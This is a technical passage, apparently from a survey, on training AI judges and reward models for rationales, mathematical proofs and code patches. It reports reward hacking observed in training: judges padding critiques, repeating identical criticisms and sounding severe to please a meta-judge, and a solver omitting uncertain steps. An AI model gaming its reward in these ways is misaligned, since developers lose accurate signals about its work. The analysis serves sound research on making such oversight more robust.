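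The student gets a target for every token, as in distillation, but learns from text it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. The method doesn't require a stronger model or a meta-judge, but the model must be able to understand a short note.

Much of the training signal comes from the passages where the judge chooses its criteria. Hong and colleagues examined 102 judgements and found that these passages, which name and define the criteria, made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

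#### Leaving out the most confident corrections

The annotator's note can make the teacher's predictions more or less certain. In one example, an annotator wrote that an answer was "difficult to read", and the teacher put almost all its probability on "Readability" as the criterion. In another, a student judging a story put 83% of its probability on "Originality". The annotator had stressed factually verifiable details in the note, and the teacher spread its probability over "Correctness", "Error", "Fidelity" and other words.

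Hong and colleagues measure the difference with entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out:

entropy shift = entropy of the student − entropy of the teacher

They then leave out the positions in each judgement where the shift is largest, which are those where the note made the teacher most certain. They argue that these positions teach the student to memorise a particular word, while the others teach it which kinds of criteria would suit the pair. That explanation is an interpretation, but masking these positions did improve accuracy for both a 4B and a 30B model on RM-Bench, which differs from the training data.

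On the subjective categories tested, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate than judges trained with Dr. GRPO. They were only competitive on objective categories, such as mathematics and code. This fits the feedback they were given, since a note that accuracy was decisive helps a judge choose what to look for but not carry out a long calculation without mistakes.

### Comparing rationales that share a verdict

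In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published a training method that needs no reference rationales. The method, DeCert, treats a rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be enough to justify the verdict. It gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Soundness* concerns the evidence and inferences. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
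- *Coverage* measures how many of the important differences the rationale deals with. The model that lists these differences doesn't see the judge's rationale or verdict.
- *Decision support* measures whether the verdict would still follow in the least favourable case that the rationale leaves open.

Here is an invented example of decision support. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and style 0.4, and each criterion gets a value from −1 (strongly favours B) to 1 (strongly favours A). The rationale establishes that accuracy has a value of at least 0.5 but contains nothing about style. In the worst case for A, style has a value of −1, and the total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1. The rationale therefore doesn't guarantee the verdict "A is better". If it had also established that the styles were equally good, the total would be at least 0.3, and the verdict would follow.

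The overall quality Q is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one very low score lowers Q a lot. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63.

For each training pair, Sun and colleagues collect eight judgements, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and rank them by

(V + λQ) / (1 + λ), with λ between 0 and 1

As in the other methods, any judgement with the right verdict outranks any judgement with the wrong one. When the eight judgements include both right and wrong verdicts, the best and worst judgements form a training pair. When all eight verdicts are right, the best and worst rationales form a pair if their quality differs by enough. The judge first learns to reproduce the highest-ranked judgements, then learns from these pairs through DPO. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs compare rationales with the same verdict, which could not be ranked by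 verdict labels alone.

The team also trained judges on data selected by verdict alone from the same source. Compared with those judges, DeCert raised Qwen3-8B's score on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 76.2%, and the share of JudgeBench pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 48.3% to 52.0%. For a Llama 8B judge, the scores rose from 63.3% to 67.0% and from 39.1% to 42.6%. Neither version was trained on pairs with the answers deliberately swapped, so the gain on JudgeBench didn't come from training aimed at position bias.

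In the same tests, R-Align's 8B judge scored 72.8% and 48.6%, about the same as the verdict-only Qwen judge. But R-Align's judge was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show which way of scoring rationales is better. More usefully, the tests show that rationale supervision can help without reference explanations. DeCert still depends on models to extract and check the claims, and both steps can introduce errors.

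### When the meta-judge becomes the target

When a meta-judge supplies part of the reward, the judge can learn to exploit the meta-judge's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues saw this more than once.

The method first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the judge mentioned. The judge learned to write a very large number of criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. This is one reason the final method uses F1. If a human gives two reasons and the judge gives ten that include both, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.33, too low for the bonus.

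In long training runs, the judge learned to exploit F1 in a different way, by repeating identical criticisms. Its outputs became extremely long and its score for reasons rose, but its verdicts got worse. The team changed the meta-judge's instructions so that it first checks for repeated points and gives a score of zero if it finds any.

The other two rewards seem to leave some room for padding. Under the Qwen team's average precision, extra reasons at the end of the list never lower the score, and the team didn't limit the number of reasons during training. R-Align's meta-judge checks for the decisive factors and isn't instructed to penalise additional points. A judge that lists every difference it can find is more likely to include the decisive one, even if it can't identify which one that is.

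#### How much meta-judge errors matter

A meta-judge doesn't need to be perfect to improve on the outcome reward. GPT-5 mini, which scored critiques during RM-NLHF's training, agreed with 42 of the team's 49 hand labels, or 86%. The sample is small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Suppose the meta-judge accepts 86% of sound rationales and 14% of unsound ones, whatever the verdict. If the reward requires both a right verdict and an accepted rationale, the average rewards in the earlier example of sound reasoning, coin tosses and length become:

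| Reasoning | Outcome reward | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Prefers the longer answer | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The gap between sound reasoning and the length cue grows from 0.10 to 0.69, whereas requiring the same verdict in both orders narrowed it.

This calculation assumes that the meta-judge errs at random, but a judge in training will pick up any pattern in the errors. If the meta-judge tends to accept critiques that sound severe, for example, the judge can learn to sound severe. Wang and colleagues found that their judge used words such as "unusable", "critical" and "incorrect" more often than the outcome-trained judge did, and words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. They see this as a sign of more precise criticism, and the results on HumanEval+ support that interpretation. But word counts alone can't distinguish a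 judge that finds more errors from one that has learned to imitate error reports. The calculation also assumes that the rationale is the real basis of the verdict, so it doesn't cover judges that choose a response by its length and then find good reasons for the choice.

All three teams graded their finished judges with a different model from the one used as the meta-judge in training. This gives some protection against a judge that has learned one model's quirks, but less against quirks that the models share or gaps in the references. Human grading would be a stronger check, but the human checks in these papers mostly tested the meta-judge on small samples. Lai and colleagues' 53 rationales, for instance, came from the original Qwen3-14B, which had not yet been trained to earn the meta-judge's approval. None of the teams had people systematically grade the trained judges' rationales.

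Such grading is expensive, and so are human critiques. R-Align avoids most of that expense by using Gemini 3 Pro's references. Wang and colleagues also warn that the reasons given in HelpSteer3's human critiques may not suit people from other regions or cultures, who can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

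## Judging mathematics

Labels for mathematics are much easier to get than human critiques, because many problems come with an answer key. But Wang and colleagues' argument that a right answer implies right working applies only to a model that solves problems. A judge that decides whether a finished solution is correct has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can pick the right one by chance.

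An answer key makes the label reliable, but it doesn't make the judge's verdict harder to guess. In the triangle problem from *Think-RM*, a model that guesses whole numbers will almost never find the correct answer, 315, while a judge that guesses at random has an even chance of correctly rejecting a solution that ends in 363.

### What an answer key can label

The simplest task in judging mathematics is checking a final answer against the answer key. A program usually does this by comparing text or simplifying algebra. Developers need a judge only for answers that the program can't match, such as a formula in an unusual form. The judge can ignore the steps that led to the answer.

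Developers can label a pair of solutions by checking which one reaches the known answer. The judge is supposed to compare the working, but it can instead solve the problem itself or recall the answer, then look only at the last line of each solution. A judge that identified the correct answer to half of its problems and guessed at random on the rest would be right 75% of the time. If both solutions reach the right answer, the known answer can't show which is better.

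A proof often has no final answer to compare with a reference, so someone has to read the argument to label it right or wrong. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, because a program can check them step by step.

### Right answers with faulty derivations

Developers can also use an answer key to label whole solutions as right or wrong, but these labels are reliable only if right answers come from sound reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Right Is Not Enough*, using 146 competition problems that ask for a final answer. Two models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions, and mathematics graduate students graded the reasoning.

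| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Half of the right answers had faulty reasoning, including all 13 on IMO problems. None of the 29 solutions with wrong answers was sound.

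Suppose a developer labelled these 146 solutions with the answer key and trained a judge on the labels. A perfect judge of reasoning would accept 58 solutions and reject 88, so its verdicts would match 87 of the labels, or 60%. A judge that accepted everything would match 117, or 80%, so it would earn a higher outcome reward than the perfect judge.

The share of right answers reached by faulty reasoning depends on the standard. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the previous ones, so a solution that relies on a correct pattern without proving it counts as faulty. The share can also rise with the difficulty of the problems, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no right answers with faulty reasoning on MATH-500. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time and sound reasoning 95% of the time. If 60% of attempts are sound, about 3%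 of the right answers have faulty reasoning. If only 5% of attempts are sound, half of them do. A large answer space makes lucky answers rare, but sound solutions to hard problems may be just as rare.

Models can also reach right answers without luck or sound working. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied faulty solutions in which a 4-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer. Some contained numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, the working broke down and the correct result then appeared with no derivation, which the team calls a miracle step.

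To see where such results come from, the team made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 likeliest answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test, and for 83% of problems with miracle steps. Answers on AIME, one of the tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are a likely contributor, and a large range of possible answers does not stop a model from recalling one it has memorised.

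Stronger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. The team picked 32 problems on which every right answer from the small model had faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but 4 of those answers had faulty reasoning, as did 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, since these 32 seem easier to answer correctly with faulty reasoning.

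Conversely, a wrong answer may follow mostly good work. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering calculations, up to a quarter of some models' wrong answers came after the model had reached every expected intermediate result.

### Whether rewarding answers improves the working

Researchers disagree about what happens to faulty derivations when a solver trains on final answers. Part of the dispute concerns Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. A trained model usually beats its base model when K is 1, but the base model often catches up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only increases how often the model produces solutions the base model could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's extra successes are right answers with wrong working, so their measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires a correct chain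 of thought.

The trained model's lead on AIME under this measure is the best evidence that answer rewards encourage sound reasoning. The lead was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In the team's own training run, accuracy on hard questions rose faster than the share of right answers that had sound reasoning.

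In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers and used another model to check the reasoning behind the correct ones. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%.

The two results may be compatible. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, while 30% of right answers still come from faulty reasoning. Sound solutions with right answers then grow from 28% to 49% of all attempts, as we would expect from Wen and colleagues' theorem, but faulty solutions with right answers also grow, from 12% to 21%. If sound reasoning gives the right answer 95% of the time, faulty reasoning in this example goes from being right 17% of the time to 43%, because training removes the faulty methods that fail and keeps the ones that work.

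Correct answers seem more likely to come with faulty reasoning when there are fewer possible answers. In Ding and colleagues' study, people checked the reasoning behind correct answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. They found faults in 5 of 40 answers from two years of AIME and in 10 of 20 from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The tests also differ in subject, so the number of possible answers may not explain the whole gap.

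### How DeepSeekMath-V2 grades proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge for proofs, where an answer key is no help. They collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of contests and had a model write proofs. Experts then scored a sample of them:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or critical gap

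The judge, which the team calls a verifier, reads a proof without a reference solution, describes any faults and gives a score. The team trained it with GRPO, and an output in the right format earned

R = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

This reward does not depend on which faults the judge describes. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the expert scored it 0. If the judge overlooks the division, objects to a valid use of induction and gives the proof 0, it earns the full reward. Guessing is also easy with only three possible scores, and a judge that always gives 0.5 never earns a reward below 0.5.

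Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-judge. Experts graded the judge's analyses, and the team used these grades to train a model that checks whether the claimed faults exist and justify the score. Its grade is 1 if all the claimed faults are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 if none is. Inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit the faults also limits the grade to 0.5. The judge's new reward is

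R = (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|) × meta-judge's grade

The next table shows what different analyses would earn if the meta-judge made no mistakes.

| Expert's score | Faults the judge describes | Judge's score | Reward for score alone | Reward with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The real one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | The real one and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Only invented ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
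| 0 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Only invented ones | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The meta-judge removes the reward for inventing faults, but it doesn't look for faults that the judge missed. It is instructed to accept the fault analysis of any judgement that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score penalises missed faults. If a proof has minor errors, a judge now earns more by overlooking them than by inventing others. A judge that approves a sound proof without checking anything still earns the full reward.

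On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same. Measuring only score accuracy would have missed this improvement. The meta-judge assigned the grades, so part of the rise may come from the judge learning what the meta-judge grades highly. But the averages may understate the change on analyses that claim faults, because the meta-judge approves those that claim none almost automatically. If half of the analyses claimed no faults and all of these got a 1, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

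#### Labels without experts

Checking a claimed fault is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues used such checks to label new proofs automatically. The judge writes several analyses of a proof, and the meta-judge votes several times on each analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-judge confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

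Repeating the analysis helps with faults that the judge sometimes notices. If it spots a fault 10% of the time, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will mention it. But if the judge never notices a fault, the proof may get a label of 1, and the next version of the judge will learn from that label.

#### Training a model to write proofs

The team also used the judge to train a policy model that writes proofs. When this model graded its own proofs, it tended to rate them as correct even when the judge could easily find flaws. The team therefore made it write a self-assessment after each proof and based 24% of the reward on that assessment. A failed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model identifies its real faults and scores it 0, and nothing if the model rates it perfect.

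With extensive search at test time, the final model fully solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Experts graded these proofs, so the model can't have earned its scores by misleading an automated judge, as Liu and colleagues' policy models did. The results don't show how much the meta-judge contributed, because they all come from one model.

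### Asking for the first wrong step

A developer can make a correct verdict harder to guess by asking the judge where a solution first goes wrong. A 50-step solution has 51 possible answers, one for each step and one for "no error", so a uniform guess is right about 2% of the time.

*FaithSieve* (2026), which uses formal verification to help find errors in written proofs, reports two measures that reflect this difference. Binary accuracy requires only a correct decision about whether a proof is valid. Exact accuracy also requires identifying the step where the error occurs if the proof is invalid.

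A judge can often guess correctly more than 2% of the time. If half of the solutions are correct, always answering "no error" is right half the time. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Hard2Verify* that models tend to begin solutions correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so the first error is more likely at some steps than at others.

The extra answers help only if the reward depends on them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a grading prompt under which the judge must quote the first error and then write "correct" or "incorrect". If a developer rewarded only that last word, the reward would again depend only on a choice between two verdicts.

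Ding and colleagues designed their judge's reward to discourage such guessing. The judge reads solutions with right final answers and earns 1 for correctly deciding whether the reasoning is sound, or −1 for a wrong decision. When it correctly calls a solution faulty, it also loses

distance between the named step and the first wrong step / number of steps

If the first error in a 50-step solution is at step 31, the reward is 1 for naming step 31, 0.9 for step 36 and 0.4 for step 1. The penalty is mild, since a randomly chosen step would get 0.74 on average. But it produces differences in reward that GRPO can learn from, even when every rollout correctly calls the solution faulty.

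Before this training, the 4B judge caught 97.9% of faulty solutions, but only 69.4% of the solutions it called faulty were actually faulty. Ding and colleagues found that models like this one often object to trivial flaws, such as unsimplified fractions. After training, the judge caught 91.4% of faulty solutions, and 87.5% of those it called faulty were. Overall, it slightly outperformed Qwen3-32B, the much larger model that had supplied its training labels (F1 of 89.4 against 87.8).

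The team then used the judge to train solvers. A right answer earned a reward of 1, or 0 if the judge flagged its reasoning as faulty, and a wrong answer earned −1. A 32B solver trained this way scored 33.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 29.5% for a version trained on answers alone. Qwen3-32B flagged faulty reasoning in 1.7% of the first version's right answers, compared with 10.9% of the second's. People also checked 20 right answers from each version and found none with faulty reasoning from the first and one from the second.

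Step verdicts were also used to reward the solver for the share of its steps before the first error, but this backfired because the solver learned to leave out steps it was not confident about.

### How well judges find the step

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as judges on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 50%.

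| Judge | Whole solution right or wrong | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0% | 49.4% |

Judges that score near 50% can behave very differently. The paper also reports the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which lets us work out both. When asked for the first wrong step, Llama 3.3 70B approved about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 52% right in both groups, so it reported an error in nearly half of the correct solutions.

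The whole-solution verdicts come from a prompt about every step, while the other column comes from a prompt for only the first error, so the difficulty of locating an error is not the only difference between the columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved at least 80% of the correct solutions with the prompt about every step.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5, given a reference solution, to find the earliest error in solutions to mathematics problems.

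A judge can also explain an error correctly and still name the wrong step. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a solution that gets the sign of the sine wrong in the fourth quadrant. A GPT-4-based tutor explained the mistake correctly but placed it at step 3 instead of step 2, so it got no credit, whereas Ding and colleagues' reward would have deducted only a little.

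### What step labels cost

Labelling Pandit and colleagues' 200 solutions took more than 500 hours of human work, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. Most of the annotators had advanced training in mathematics, and each solution went through three rounds of review. Naming the first wrong step may add little work to a careful verdict on a proof, since a grader already has to check every step before approving the proof. Using an answer key saves much more time because no one has to read the working.

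Ding and colleagues trained their judge on about 85,000 solutions. Labelling these by hand, at two and a half hours each, would take over 200,000 hours. The team instead had Qwen3-32B examine each solution three times and kept only those for which all three results agreed. This removes many of the model's random mistakes, but not those where it overlooks the same error in a solution every time.

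## Judging code

Tests do for code roughly what an answer key does for mathematics. A developer can run thousands of candidate programs and label each one pass or fail without anyone reading them. Tests usually exist only for the training problems, because a user who asks for a new program rarely supplies any. The judge therefore has to learn to predict which programs would pass from their text alone.

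### Labels from running the program

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. Program A handles every list, but program B doesn't average the two middle values when a list has an even number of items. Both pass a test with the list 3, 1, 2, but B returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. The developer labels A as better. In training, the judge is given the task and both programs, but not the tests or their results, and is rewarded for choosing A.

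As with an answer key, the label is easy to obtain, but the verdict is still easy to guess. The judge can earn the reward by working through an even-length list, picking the longer program or guessing at random.

Alternatively, the judge can run code itself, as TIR-Judge does. It then has to choose the four-item list as a test input, because running the programs on three items would show no difference between them.

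*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports ("issues") from open-source Python projects. A coding agent reads the issue, explores the project's files and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes hidden tests. The paper's agent resolved 34.4% of issues in one attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, at least one patch was right for 64.4% of issues, so a perfect judge choosing among the patches could have reached that figure.

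A judge that only read the attempts and a second agent that wrote and ran its own tests each levelled off at around 42–43%. Using both raised the result to 51%. The generated tests often failed to separate right patches from wrong ones. The reading judge separated them better, but sometimes relied more on what the coding agent had written about its work than on the patch. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also reports that generated tests combined with written criteria can select better patches than either alone.

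### Choosing among programs with a small judge

In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters to choose among candidate programs. The judge compares two programs at a time and writes its reasons before choosing one. After up to eight comparisons, the program chosen most often wins.

The reward is 1 for choosing a program that passes, 0.5 for a wrong choice and 0 for an unreadable output. The half point matters only when some outputs in a group are unreadable, because GRPO's scaling otherwise makes this reward identical to the ordinary outcome reward. In a group with four right choices, four wrong ones and eight unreadable outputs, the average reward is 0.375. A wrong choice scores above that average, so training encourages it too.

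#### Giving some training problems more weight

A judge trained on old problems has to work on new ones, which may be harder and come with programs from stronger models. The team had plenty of old problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding programming problems, but few recent ones. They used the recent problems to decide how much each older one should count:

1. The judge takes one training step on the older problems, using their current weights.
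2. The team measures the judge's loss on the recent problems.
3. The weight of an older problem rises if learning from it also lowers the loss on the recent ones, and falls if it raises that loss.

With GRPO, the size of the change in a problem's weight also depends on √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of choosing correctly, so problems the judge has already mastered gain little weight. Midway through training, weights were rising for about 60% of medium and hard problems and 45% of easy ones.

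DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote four candidate programs for each test problem. The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen program passed every test.

| Judge | All 131 problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 79.9% | 62.0% |
| GRPO on recent problems only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO on old and recent problems together | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| GRPO on old problems, equal weights | 83.4% | 69.0% |
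| GRPO on old problems, learned weights | 84.7% | 71.6% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which included a short supervised warm-up. The learned weights added 1.4 points overall and 2.6 on hard problems. Both gains are statistically significant over ten evaluations, but those evaluations only sampled again from the same trained judge, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

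Qin and colleagues also tried three forms of preference optimisation, including DPO. Average accuracy across the three rose from 82.2% with equal weights to between 82.9% and 83.5% with learned weights, which suggests that learned weights are useful with methods other than GRPO. These scores are slightly below GRPO's, even though the judge had 14 billion parameters. But the judge started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which is older than the Qwen3 model used with GRPO, so the comparison can't show which training method is better.

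#### How large the gains are

All four candidate programs passed for 83 of the 131 problems and none passed for 17, so the choice mattered for only 31. Choosing at random would score 76.0% on average, and a perfect judge would score 87.0%. In the team's main evaluation, JURIST chose a passing program for 28 of the 31 problems. DeepSeek GRM, a larger judge with 16 billion parameters, did so for 26, and random choice would average 16 or 17. JURIST is clearly much better than chance, but it beat DeepSeek GRM by only two problems.

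Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than JURIST overall, at 86.3% against 84.7%, and the two tied on hard problems. Its judgements cost $106 per evaluation, compared with $0.23 for JURIST's. JURIST averaged 58.0% over candidates from four different models, compared with 56.5% for RM-R1 and 53.0% for random choice.

JURIST's rationales averaged about 1,200 tokens, compared with 5,700 for the untrained model. When the team had JURIST choose without writing a rationale, its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.2%, a difference of two problems. Much of its skill therefore doesn't depend on the written reasons. The team didn't measure how often those reasons are sound.

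### When the tests are wrong

A test suite can reject a correct program or pass a wrong one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One issue was a request for a class-diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't named in the issue, so a working patch with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't requested in the issue. One issue covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

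The 138 audited tasks were the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, not a random sample. Flawed tests are one reason a capable model may keep failing. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full set of 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found fewer wrongful rejections. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

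After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the problem the engineers chose most often. A contributor to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, separately audited the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

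People have checked these benchmarks with some care, but training sets may well be worse. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that automated pipelines produce most training tasks for coding agents, and that nobody has checked the quality of the tests.

#### What a one-sided error teaches

Suppose a developer labels 100 patches by running tests on them, and 50 of the patches are correct. The tests reject every wrong patch, but also 10 of the correct ones because they use an unexpected function name. A judge that can always tell correct patches from wrong ones matches 90 of the labels, but a judge that also rejects patches without the expected name matches all 100 and earns more reward.

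The errors change the judge's behaviour even if it can't tell which correct patches the tests will reject. Let c be the judge's estimate of the chance that a patch is correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and w the share of wrong patches that they pass. Then

P(tests pass) = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)w

To earn the most reward, the judge should accept a patch whenever this exceeds one half.

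| Errors in the tests | Accept when c is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Reject 20% of correct patches | 62.5% |
| Pass 20% of wrong patches | 37.5% |
| Reject 10% of correct patches and pass 10% of wrong ones | 50% |

A judge becomes too harsh if it is trained on overly strict tests, and too lenient if the tests are weak. If the two kinds of test error balance, its threshold for accepting a patch stays the same. With strict enough tests, the judge would learn to reject a patch that it considers 60% likely to be correct.

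In pairwise training with the strict tests, the judge is never rewarded for preferring a wrong patch to a correct one, because every passing patch is correct. But 10 of the 60 failing patches are also correct. If the developer pairs passing and failing patches at random, both patches are correct in a sixth of the pairs, and in those pairs the label depends only on the function name.

A judge may have memorized such names. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. On one task that required a parameter called "edit_only", GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes that a later version had introduced that parameter. A judge built on such a model could accept patches that resemble the memorized fix, without working out whether a different patch would also solve the problem.

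### Judging a coding agent's whole attempt

A judge of coding agents can read either the final patch alone or the whole attempt, including the agent's thoughts, commands and the output of any tests it ran. The whole attempt contains more evidence, but also the agent's own claims about how well it did. All the judges in the next table read the whole attempt.

Shum and colleagues trained a judge, SWE-RM, to select patches and supply rewards. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained another judge that explains its verdicts.

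| Judge | Longest attempt it reads | Output | Training on pass/fail labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | 256,000 tokens | "Yes" or "no" | Supervised |
| R2E-Gym's reading judge | Not compared here | "Yes" or "no" | Supervised |
| SWE-Critix | 64,000 tokens | Rationale, then "yes" or "no" | Distillation, then GRPO |

SWE-RM and the R2E-Gym judge turn their verdict into a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Neither writes a rationale, so their training is label-only.

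A judge cannot score coding attempts that are longer than its token limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of attempts, and using it to choose one of 32 attempts per issue resolved 67.4% of issues. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and the share of issues resolved rose to 74.4%.

#### Good at choosing, bad at rewarding

Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their judge that seemed equally good at selection, raising the share of issues resolved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used each one to reward a coding agent during reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with one, but its training became unstable and collapsed with the other.

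Here is how that can happen, with invented scores for four attempts at the same issue:

| Attempt | Tests | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both judges select attempt 1, which passes. But reinforcement learning uses all four scores and compares each with the average, which is 0.5 for both judges. Judge B's rewards therefore encourage the failed attempt 3 and discourage the successful attempt 2.

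AUC measures this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 1 for judge A and 0.75 for judge B. In the real experiment, the two judges' AUCs differed by 0.095. The judge with the higher AUC was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the actual rate of success. Because the judges differed in both respects, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The training method, GSPO, compares attempts at the same issue, as GRPO does, so a judge that scored every attempt at an issue too high by the same amount would do no harm.

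The finished SWE-RM worked best in combination with tests. With s as its score between 0 and 1, the reward was

R = 1 + s if the tests pass, s if they fail, and s − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish

A passing attempt always gets at least as much reward as a failing one. The judge ranks attempts with the same test result, which gives the agent something to learn from even when every attempt fails. If the tests wrongly reject a correct patch, the judge can raise its reward by giving it a high score, but not above the reward of a passing attempt.

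On SWE-bench Verified, this reward trained an agent that resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. That is 15 issues out of 500, which could be partly chance, but the combination also won on the other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
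| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
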